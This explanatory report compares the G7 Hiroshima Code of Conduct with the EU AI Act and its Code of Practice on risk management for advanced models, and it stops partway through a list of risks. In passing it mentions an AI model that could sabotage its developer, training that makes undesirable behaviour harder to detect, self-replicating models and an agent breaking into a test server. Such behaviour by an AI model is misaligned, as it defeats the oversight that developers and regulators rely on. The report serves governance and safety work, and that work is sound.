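# Identifying, assessing and mitigating risk under the G7 Code of Conduct and the EU AI Act

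## The two texts, whom they cover and what force they have

Risk management for artificial intelligence means finding out what harm an AI model could do, judging how likely and serious that harm is, and reducing it. Governments have used two international texts to ask the developers of the most advanced models to do this. The G7 Code is a voluntary code of conduct that the Group of Seven, a forum of large industrial democracies, published in October 2023. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024.

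The Act's passage on these models is short. In July 2025 a group of independent experts completed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), whose Safety and Security chapter turns that passage into a procedure. Like the G7 Code, the EU Code is voluntary. Ignoring the G7 Code breaks no rule, but a company that declines to sign the EU Code must still comply with the Act.

### The G7 Code

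The G7 Code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on AI governance that the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency and named after the city that hosted that year's summit. Publication came on 30 October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The full text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, contains 11 actions for organisations. In a line each:

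1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle, before and after release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, and where appropriate incidents and patterns of misuse, after deployment.
3. Report publicly what a system can do, where it fails and which uses suit it.
4. Share information on risks and incidents with industry, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
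6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example by watermarking, where that is feasible.
8. Give priority to research that reduces societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as the climate crisis, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.
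11. Manage the quality of input data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

It is hard to tell whether a given developer falls under these actions. The G7 addresses organisations that develop "advanced AI systems", a term it explains almost circularly as the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems. It gives no compute threshold, benchmark or list of companies. Possible endorsers include firms, universities, charities and public bodies.

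The Code is similarly loose about the "risk-based approach" that organisations should take to all 11 actions. The nearest thing to an explanation is a phrase asking them to act "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", meaning that greater risks call for greater effort. Each organisation must work out for itself how to measure risk and how much effort a given level of risk requires.

The wording also varies in strength, often within a single action. Most sentences use "should", but organisations are only "encouraged to consider" bounty schemes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The strongest verb, "commit", appears in slightly odd places. Under Action 1, organisations commit to "devote attention" to a list of risks ranging from weapons of mass destruction to disinformation, but only "as appropriate". Testing, surely the more important half of the action, comes under "should",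 as does the advice to test at several checkpoints and in secure environments. Organisations also commit to have a process for managing vulnerabilities under Action 6, and to conduct and fund safety research under Action 8. These terms are loose enough that an organisation could endorse them all in good faith and still be unable to tell, a year later, whether it had met them.

The governments behind the G7 Code called on organisations to follow its actions while states worked on more lasting and detailed rules. They accepted that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions, so a binding law in Europe and lighter guidance in Japan can both count as ways of carrying out the Code. The governments also promised monitoring tools, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, launched a voluntary questionnaire for this purpose.

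The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, supported the G7 effort and wanted it to go further. But its spring 2024 paper, *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, judged the actions too vague for developers to sign up to or implement without more detail.

### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act sets, in stages, the boundary that the G7 left open. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* puts a model in this class if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or individual arithmetic steps). The "provider" is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed,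 and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, covers providers outside the EU on the same terms as those inside it.

All providers of general-purpose models must produce some documents, chiefly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The heavier duties fall only on providers of models "with systemic risk". Under the definition in Article 3(65), which the European Union's *Article 55* quotes, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a harm that any small model could cause just as easily does not count. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable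 harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through all the products and companies that build on the model.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve. A model that met it in 2024 might be well short of the best models of 2026, and the definition alone does not settle how that model should then be classified.

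Legislators therefore added a numerical threshold in Article 51(2), under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This provision is unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide have models above the threshold.

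Compute is a rough proxy, and the Act allows for errors in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it says the figure is currently under review. Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

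Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission about its model without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Counting from when this becomes known makes the deadline much earlier, as a worked case shows.

### A hypothetical coding agent

Take an invented company that is training a model to write and repair software on its own. The hypothetical model has 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the company trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which text and code are split. Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations: for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. For the invented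 model:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the threshold. At this size, the model passes 10^25 FLOP after roughly 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through the run. But the company knows from its training plan that the model will cross the threshold, so the two-week notification period can begin well before the model is finished, and arguably before the run starts.

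The estimate assumes that the model uses all 400 billion parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models only that fraction belongs in the formula. If the invented model used 40 billion parameters per token, the result would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply, though the Commission could still designate the model. Under recital 111 of the Act, compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data counts in addition to the main training run if these steps serve to make the model more capable before deployment.

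A coding tool would probably still count as "general-purpose", however the company markets it. The test is what the model can competently do, and a model trained on this much text and code can also draft a contract or explain a chemistry paper.

The agent a customer buys is a system made up of the model and software that lets it open files, run programs and use the internet. The duties for systemic risk attach to the model. But in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask signatories to take into account the reasonably foreseeable system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and computing power available when it runs. The invented company therefore cannot assess its model only as a text generator if it plans to give it access to a command line.

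### The four duties, and what the 2026 amendment changed

Under Article 55(1), the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, together with their sources, whether the risks arise from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it;
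- to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The articles contain little else on the substance. No provision defines "adequate" cybersecurity or an acceptable level of systemic risk. Legislators left the detail to codes of practice, which the AI Office is to encourage under Article 56. The codes must cover at least the types and sources of systemic risk and the measures for assessing and managing it, in proportion to its severity and probability. The Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for a finished code. Drafting began in October 2024, and the final version came out in July 2025 after three published drafts, about two months late.

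The EU amended the AI Act through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment gave companies more time to meet the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in certain regulated products. These duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, and legislators rewrote only one paragraph in Articles 51 to 56, Article 56(6).

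The old paragraph let the Commission approve a code of practice by a formal implementing act. Under the new paragraph, in the European Union's *Article 56*, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations and publishes its view of the code's adequacy. The change is small, but the accompanying explanation helps to settle an argument about what force the EU Code has.

### What signing the EU Code is worth

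Under Article 55(2), a company gains a "presumption of conformity" by following European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In EU product law, this presumption means that the authorities must treat the company as compliant until they can show otherwise. It applies only to the extent that a standard covers the duty in question. Following the EU Code does not give a company this presumption, although commentators sometimes write that it does.

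The same paragraph has weaker wording for codes of practice, which providers "may rely on" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. In the EU Code's opening objectives, Samwald and colleagues write that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, the European Union describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and states that they do not grant a presumption of conformity. Legislators therefore saw no need for formal approval by implementing act and dropped it.

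In the consolidated text in the European Union's *General-purpose AI models*, Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the amendment removed the approval procedure. Recital 41 fills the gap by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", but it cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, which is presumably a mistake for Article 55(2). These drafting problems are unlikely to affect the outcome of a case, and the Commission and the member states have in any event confirmed the EU Code as an adequate voluntary tool.

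Signatories mainly get easier dealings with their supervisor, the AI Office, which knows in advance what each company has promised and can check that instead of having to judge a method it has never seen. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises signatories "increased trust". Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) describes the benefit as legal certainty, which is somewhat overstated because signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

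Under Article 55(2), a provider that does not sign the EU Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". It has the same four duties, but it must design its own way of meeting them and persuade the Commission that it is good enough. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. The EU Code therefore remains the standard for comparison even for a non-signatory, and not signing may save little effort.

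In September 2026 the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* listed 21 companies as signatories of the code as a whole. They include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other 13 are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. The total is a poor guide to how many companies apply the Safety and Security chapter. Many of them have no model trained with anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, and under Article 56(7) a provider without a systemic-risk model may limit its adherence to the ordinary duties on documentation and copyright.

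Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta signed none of the chapters. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* quotes Meta's complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", and notes that Meta must still comply with the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

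### When the duties apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to every model placed on the EU market from that day. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Fines became possible on the same date. Under Article 111(3), a provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

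The law already applied during the year without enforcement. A provider that released a large model in November 2025, for example, had to carry out the same risk assessment as one that releases a model today. If the invented company puts its coding agent on sale in Europe in early 2027, it will get no transition period.

### Models in development and models that stay inside the company

Does Article 55 already apply to the invented company if its own engineers use the coding agent for six months before release? The model would have access to internal code, servers and perhaps the training pipeline of its successor during that time. It could do damage there, and someone could steal it.

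The G7 asks organisations to apply the Code's actions to all stages of the lifecycle, from design to use, and does not mention a sale as the starting point, so there is little doubt that the Code covers work done before a sale. The AI Act regulates a market, and how far it applies before a sale is open to dispute.

The case for a narrow reading starts with the definitions. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point from the Act's scope. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, draws the natural conclusion that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On this view, the Act does not regulate what the company does with the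 model during the six months.

Three other passages support the opposite reading. Article 55(1)(b) refers to risks that may stem from the "development" of a model. Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble, exempts models that a provider uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and the European Commission repeated in its 2024 questions and answers that the exemption does not cover them. The Commission's guidance on scope, which its *General FAQ* summarises, treats purely internal use as enough to bring a model under the rules if the model is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

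Neither side's argument is conclusive. EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law but do not let them override those articles, so the word "always" in recital 97 cannot by itself cancel the exclusion in Article 3(63). The word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) is in a binding article, but one can read it narrowly, to mean that a company placing a model on the market must look at risks that come from how it built the model. That reading gives the word a meaning without starting the duty any earlier. On the other side, the exclusion covers models used for research, development or prototyping, and engineers who use a finished model every day to write the code that the company sells are using it in production, which is none of those things in the ordinary sense.

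The answer depends on the kind of internal use. If the invented company's engineers write customer software with the agent, that use fits the Commission's criterion of an essential internal process fairly well, and the company would be unwise to rely on the exclusion. If a small team is only testing the agent, the company seems safe in relying on it. The hardest case is a company that keeps its best model for its own AI research and never sells it. Such a model may be as risky as any product, yet the company can reasonably argue from the text of the Act that it has no obligations to the AI Office for that model.

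Signatories of the EU Code have given up part of that argument. Samwald and colleagues define the lifecycle to include development before a model reaches the market, and ask each signatory to write its company-wide risk procedure, the Framework, for the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". Signatories must finalise the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission under Article 52 or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. They also promise to run lighter tests at chosen points throughout the lifecycle. But the only fixed point for starting a full risk assessment is before the model goes on the market, with repeats if circumstances later change, so a model that never goes on the market never has to undergo one. The invented company would therefore run lighter tests while its engineers use the agent in-house, and do the full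 assessment before the first European customer logs in.

### How much of the G7 Code went into the EU text

The G7 published its code in the last weeks of the negotiations on the AI Act, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act told CSIS that the G7 Code directly inspired some sections of it. Their testimony deserves some caution because they are unnamed and the CSIS paper was funded by the Japanese government, which chaired the G7 when the code was written. CSIS also misread GPAI, the Act's abbreviation for general-purpose AI, as the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

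CSIS quotes its example from a draft, where the passage was in Article 52. It is now in Article 56(1), under which the AI Office encourages codes of practice "taking into account international approaches", but the article doesn't name any particular approach. The idea of using codes at all may have come from France, Germany and Italy. Neither the Parliament nor the member states had proposed such codes for these models before the closing negotiations. In November 2023 the three governments opposed detailed rules for foundation models and suggested mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. All three belong to the G7, which had just published its own code, but this is only circumstantial evidence that the G7 code influenced their proposal.

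Recital 110 is much better evidence. It lists the risks that "international approaches" have identified so far, and the list follows Action 1 of the G7 Code item by item, often word for word. Some of that overlap proves little, because the G7 had borrowed from voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in July 2023. But those commitments did not include the G7's warning of a chain reaction whose harm could reach "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Recital 110 uses the same phrase, and "an entire domain activity" is too odd for two committees to have written independently.

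The influence was limited to content. The members of Parliament who spoke to CSIS had hoped the G7 Code would be developed enough that following it would bring a presumption of conformity with the EU's codes of practice. CSIS calculated that the G7 had until February 2025 to develop it that far. The EU Code published that July does not itself carry such a presumption, and a company that can point only to its record under the G7 Code must make its own case to the Commission, like any other non-signatory.

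## Setting up the risk-management process and assigning responsibility

Before a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, it has to decide when to test, what result would be too dangerous to accept, and which executives can delay a release. Both codes ask developers to make these decisions in advance and write them down.

In Action 5, the G7 asks organisations to "develop, implement and disclose" policies for governance and risk management. These should cover how the organisation finds, assesses, prevents and deals with risks, "where feasible" over the whole lifecycle. The organisation should update the policies regularly and train staff in their duties. Under Action 1, organisations should test "at several checkpoints", especially before deployment, but it does not specify how many checkpoints there should be or what should prompt one. A developer that tested once halfway through training,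 once at the end and once in the week before launch could reasonably claim to have followed Action 1, even if nobody had decided what would happen after a bad result.

The EU Code addresses the same topics in Commitment 1, on the Framework, and Commitment 8, on who is responsible for what. These commitments are far more detailed than the G7 Code, but the G7 Code asks for more public disclosure. It expects organisations to disclose their governance policies, whereas the EU Code asks signatories to share the full Framework only with the AI Office. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A signatory that found no such need could therefore comply with the EU Code without publishing anything, but would not meet Action 5 of the G7 Code.

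### What a Framework must contain

A Framework starts with a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, including planned steps. It must then cover several specific items.

The framework lists the trigger points at which the company will run lighter tests and gives its reasons for choosing them. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a wider group of users, more computing power at run time or a new "affordance" (something the model gains access to, such as a tool). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, wrote a template from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, based mostly on the EU Code. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes among its sample triggers each doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for more efficient training methods) and the end of each phase of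 post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. The imaginary developer also tests before it gives the model new tools, gives new teams access to it or lets it run significant internal operations.

The hypothetical coding agent from the previous section takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A doubling rule that starts at 10^24 FLOP gives six tests, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 × 10^24 FLOP. The first four come in the first 22 per cent of the run, when the model is still weak, but 44 per cent of the run passes between the fifth and the sixth. If training takes 90 days, that gap lasts 40 days. This spacing makes some sense because capabilities tend to grow with each multiplication of compute, not with each fixed addition. But 40 days is a long time if engineers are already trying out the half-trained model, so the company would do well to add a time-based rule, such as a test at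 least every two weeks.

The Framework must also contain the criteria the company will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These include systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. For each tier, the company outlines the safety and security measures it would need once a model reaches it. In METR's example for cyber offence, a model reaches the tier when it has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The hypothetical developer improves its protection against theft before it develops such a model, and introduces identity checks for users of the advanced cyber functions before it releases one. If it improved its security only after a finished model had reached the tier, it would already have kept a dangerous model on poorly protected servers.

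To act that early, a company needs some idea of when its models will reach the next tier. For each risk with tiers, the Framework must therefore include a forecast of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and may use forecasts made with other companies, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

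Suppose the invented company's current model can solve two-hour hacking challenges half the time, and the company adopts METR's eight-hour tier. The length of challenge its models can handle must double twice to reach that tier, which would take eight months if it doubles every four months and fourteen if it doubles every seven. A security team that needs a year to rebuild its systems would finish four months too late in the first case and two months early in the second, so a forecast would be of little use to the AI Office without its assumptions.

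The company must also state whether anyone outside it, including a government, influences its decisions to go ahead with a model, and by what process. The results of independent external evaluations do not belong under this item. The company may answer "no", since it only has to describe any outside influence and does not have to consult anyone. METR's template goes further for models that could do a large share of AI research. Before its imaginary developer uses such a model internally, a governance board and a third-party organisation must both approve the safety case, a structured argument that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities.

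Finally, the Framework must name who is responsible for managing the risks and explain how the company will update the document and approve the new version.

Lawyers and researchers have complained that all this leaves too much open. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a briefing from the American law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the final text contains less detail on frameworks than earlier versions and relies more on general principles. The firm suggests that the Commission may be hoping that companies will work together to arrive at common requirements. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of regulation in several jurisdictions, is harsher and finds too little operational guidance on turning the required tiers and thresholds into effective risk management. That criticism is fair about the tiers, because each signatory defines its own and two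 careful companies could define them quite differently. It is less convincing about procedure, since the EU Code is fairly exact about deadlines, approvals and the order of the steps.

### Lighter tests throughout, and a full assessment before release

A signatory assesses risk in two loops. The first is continuous and starts during development. At each trigger point, the signatory runs lighter tests, which it may automate and which need not meet the EU Code's standards for rigorous evaluations. After release, it also monitors how the model behaves in use and takes account of serious incidents. It uses what it learns to adjust its safety measures and to decide whether to investigate more broadly or deeply or start a full assessment.

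The full assessment has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that come from the model.
2. Analyse each of them.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safety or security measures and begin again at step 1.

A company has reason to go back to identification after introducing a new measure, rather than only check whether it worked, because the measure can change the risks themselves. Samwald and colleagues mention that training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. A company that repeated only its old tests might miss these instances and wrongly conclude that the measure had worked.

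The company must finish this cycle before it places the model on the market. It must repeat the cycle whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds. This can happen when the model gains tools or runs with more computing power, when customers start to use it differently, or when better test methods show that the earlier assessment was wrong. A serious incident or near miss can also give the company such grounds, even if it involved another company's similar model. For its most capable models, a signatory must also repeat the cycle at least every six months, with some exceptions.

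When the change is deliberate, the company must complete the new assessment before releasing it to customers. Suppose that in May 2027 the invented company wants to let its agent install code on customers' live servers. The model's parameters would stay the same, but it could affect much more. The company may reuse any parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate, probably including its tests of the model's knowledge of chemistry. It could hardly reuse a cyber-risk analysis based on the assumption that a human would review the code before it ran.

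The weak point of this design is the step from the first loop to the second. No rule sets which test results require a full assessment, or how quickly a worrying result must reach someone with the power to act on it. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance institute GovAI, found limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk. Companies have the same discretion over other kinds of risk. A company can reduce the problem by fixing a rule in advance. The invented company might require a new full assessment when scores on its cyber tests have risen ten percentage points since the last one, and require that the result reach its chief risk officer within a day.

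### A calendar for the hypothetical model

Suppose the invented company has no earlier model of this class and is writing its first Framework. It notifies the Commission on Monday 1 February 2027 and plans to release the coding agent on 15 March.

| Date | What the company must have done | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Confirmed its Framework | Four weeks after notification, and two weeks before release |
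| 8 March 2027 | Given the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 15 March 2027 | Finished the full assessment | Before placing the model on the market |
| 15 March 2028 | Assessed the Framework | Every 12 months from release, or sooner if there is cause |

The company chose dates on which the two deadlines for the Framework coincide. If it brought the release forward to 8 March, the Framework would be due on 22 February. Delaying the release until June would not give the company more time to prepare the Framework, which would still be due on 1 March because the deadline of four weeks from notification would then come first.

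The Framework is "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. If the invented company's rules require a board vote, the board has to hold it by 1 March, and having a good draft by that date is not enough. The AI Office may then see the document only a week before release, and the EU Code has no step where the Office approves it.

A notification date of 1 February also gives the company rather a lot of time, since the two-week notice period for a planned run of this size starts much earlier. If the invented company had notified on 1 June 2026, its Framework would have been due on 29 June 2026, more than eight months before release. The February date would suit a model that passed the threshold unexpectedly, for instance through extra fine-tuning late in development. For a planned run, the earlier date is better because the Framework is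 then in force while engineers use the agent in-house.

In the Framework assessment due by March 2028, the company reviews whether its processes are adequate for its models as they are now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It also reviews whether it has followed the Framework, and records each failure since the last assessment with the reasons. If it finds a risk of further failures, it must write a remediation plan. The company may have to do the assessment earlier, for instance if it expects that a change in how it develops models will make a risk unacceptable. If it then updates the Framework, it adds a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of the update being confirmed.

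The record of failures is probably the most revealing document in the procedure, but the duty to notify covers only the Framework and its updates, not the assessment behind them. The AI Office can ask signatories for evidence of their key decisions, but it would not receive the record automatically. The timing is also somewhat unclear for a company that releases several models a year, because the 12 months run from the release of "the model". The safe approach would be a single yearly assessment that covers all models, timed from the earliest release.

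### Who is responsible for what

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for managing risk among people at different levels of the company. It uses company law's distinction between the management body's supervisory function, which oversees the executives, and its executive function, which sets strategy and runs the business from day to day. Depending on the country, these functions belong to two separate boards or to different people on one board. Samwald and colleagues define four responsibilities and describe who should hold each, with lighter arrangements for small and medium-sized companies and the slightly larger "small mid-caps".

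| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it | In a smaller company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee the company's whole process for systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory side, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | May rest mainly with one member of the supervisory side |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, with narrower duties for the managers below them | No special arrangement |
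| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product | At least one person on the executive side |
| Assurance | Tell the supervisory side whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | The supervisory side reviews the process periodically |

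The people whose work creates a risk are responsible for managing it. The head of research decides what to train and the head of product decides what to sell, and neither can leave safety to another department. But they also have the most to lose from a delay, so the monitoring role is kept separate.

Suppose that on 8 March, a week before release, a test shows the coding agent breaking into a practice server that it failed to break into in January. Investigating the result properly would delay the launch. The head of product has promised customers the date, so if she also ran the monitoring, she would be judging evidence against her own launch. The chief risk officer does not have this conflict of interest. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide to applying general risk standards to these models, gives much the same reason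 for managing development and testing separately, which is that it allows "independent course-correction". Banks have long separated the staff who take risks from the staff who monitor those risks, and have auditors check both.

The separation has limits, because a chief risk officer usually reports to the same chief executive as the head of product and depends on the research team to explain what the model can do. Under Measure 8.2 the management body must therefore oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with responsibility for systemic risk. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a risk team that has to request it from the research team in the week before a launch will run few tests.

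A signatory can still comply without separating monitoring from research and product roles. A signatory that follows all four arrangements, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met Measure 8.1. One whose head of research does the monitoring loses that presumption and has to persuade the AI Office that its own division of duties is clear and suits the company. For smaller companies, the arrangement is only that someone on the executive side does the monitoring, without the bar on running research or product. A small company could plausibly read this as permission to combine the roles, although a founder who monitors her own research gives the AI Office much less reason for confidence.

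The wording is also unclear about who carries out the assessments. Ownership includes managing "the systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", while support and monitoring includes "conducting risk assessments". The chief risk officer's staff should probably do or check the assessments, and the owners should be answerable for acting on them. A Framework should state this explicitly, because otherwise each side may assume the other is doing them.

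The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, is a legal analysis of Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and interprets the wording in light of its context, its purpose and general principles of EU law. These include proportionality, which favours lighter arrangements where the risks are smaller, and *effet utile*, which favours readings that give a rule practical effect. Under the second principle, it is hard to defend appointing a chief risk officer without any staff. The report also compares Commitment 8's three measures with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It came out almost three months after enforcement began, so signatories had already had to assign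 these roles without it.

No matching series of reports covers the other commitments. The nearest equivalent is the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which presents the results of an AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside testers.

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The suggested signs of one include leaders who explain the Framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The G7's request for staff training is easier to carry out and to prove, but a company can train every employee and still have a culture in which nobody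 dares to question a launch date, which an anonymous survey might reveal.

### Where a Framework can be thin

METR last updated its template in August 2025, about a month after the EU Code came out, and released it for anyone to copy. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the EU Code and may not reflect its idea of a good framework. Several parts are unfinished. The forecast section has blank spaces for the dates at which the developer sees a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of passing the next tier. The template also lacks the reasons for the trigger points and the account of outside influence on decisions. For harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, METR lists possible safeguards but leaves the tier blank.

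Most of these blanks are natural in a template, because only the company itself can forecast its models or explain its choices. In a real Framework, the text that fills these blanks deserves the closest reading. A company can copy the promises to test rigorously and keep records almost word for word, so two companies with very different practices could submit nearly identical text. The blank for manipulation is different because METR wrote sample tiers for the other three risks, which suggests that a measurable threshold for manipulation is harder to write.

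Even where METR fills in a tier, it sometimes relies on developers' judgement. For chemical and biological weapons, it notes that the companies behind Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think treated their models, as a precaution, as if they might have reached a comparable threshold. In its template, METR then presumes that any model with similar scores on biological tests has also reached the tier, unless better evidence shows otherwise. This approach is practical and cautious, but it makes the tier's threshold only as reliable as the three companies' own decisions about where to set it.

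Developers that already have a safety policy have to fit it to the EU Code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that at the end of July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the code. A company's own comparison of this kind is a useful guide to its documents but weak evidence that they are adequate, because the company chooses which practices to compare with which commitments.

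In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, the policy writer Martino Lena (2026) objects to this dependence on companies' own criteria. She argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her complaint is overstated for signatories, who must justify their trigger points and acceptance criteria to the AI Office and keep track of their key decisions. It is stronger with regard to public disclosure, because a published summary may leave out most of that reasoning.

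The AI Office has started to limit at least one of these choices. It meets signatories in a taskforce, and its report on the July 2026 meeting covered "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer judge its model by the risk it adds to what other models already pose. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in the German trade publication Digital Magazin, reports that, in the Office's view, companies may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions on evidence and procedure. A company that has written one into its Framework as a routine option would be wise to revise it before the next yearly assessment.

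## Identifying the risks

A full assessment starts with a list of the harms a model could cause. Even excellent tests will miss a danger that nobody thought to test for, so both codes name some risks in advance.

Under Action 1, the G7 lists seven risks that organisations should consider when they design and run their tests:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, such as making it easier for people outside governments to develop or obtain weapons.
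2. Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, although the same abilities can help defenders.
3. Risks to health and safety, including those that arise when systems interact, use tools, control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure.
4. Models that copy themselves or train other models.
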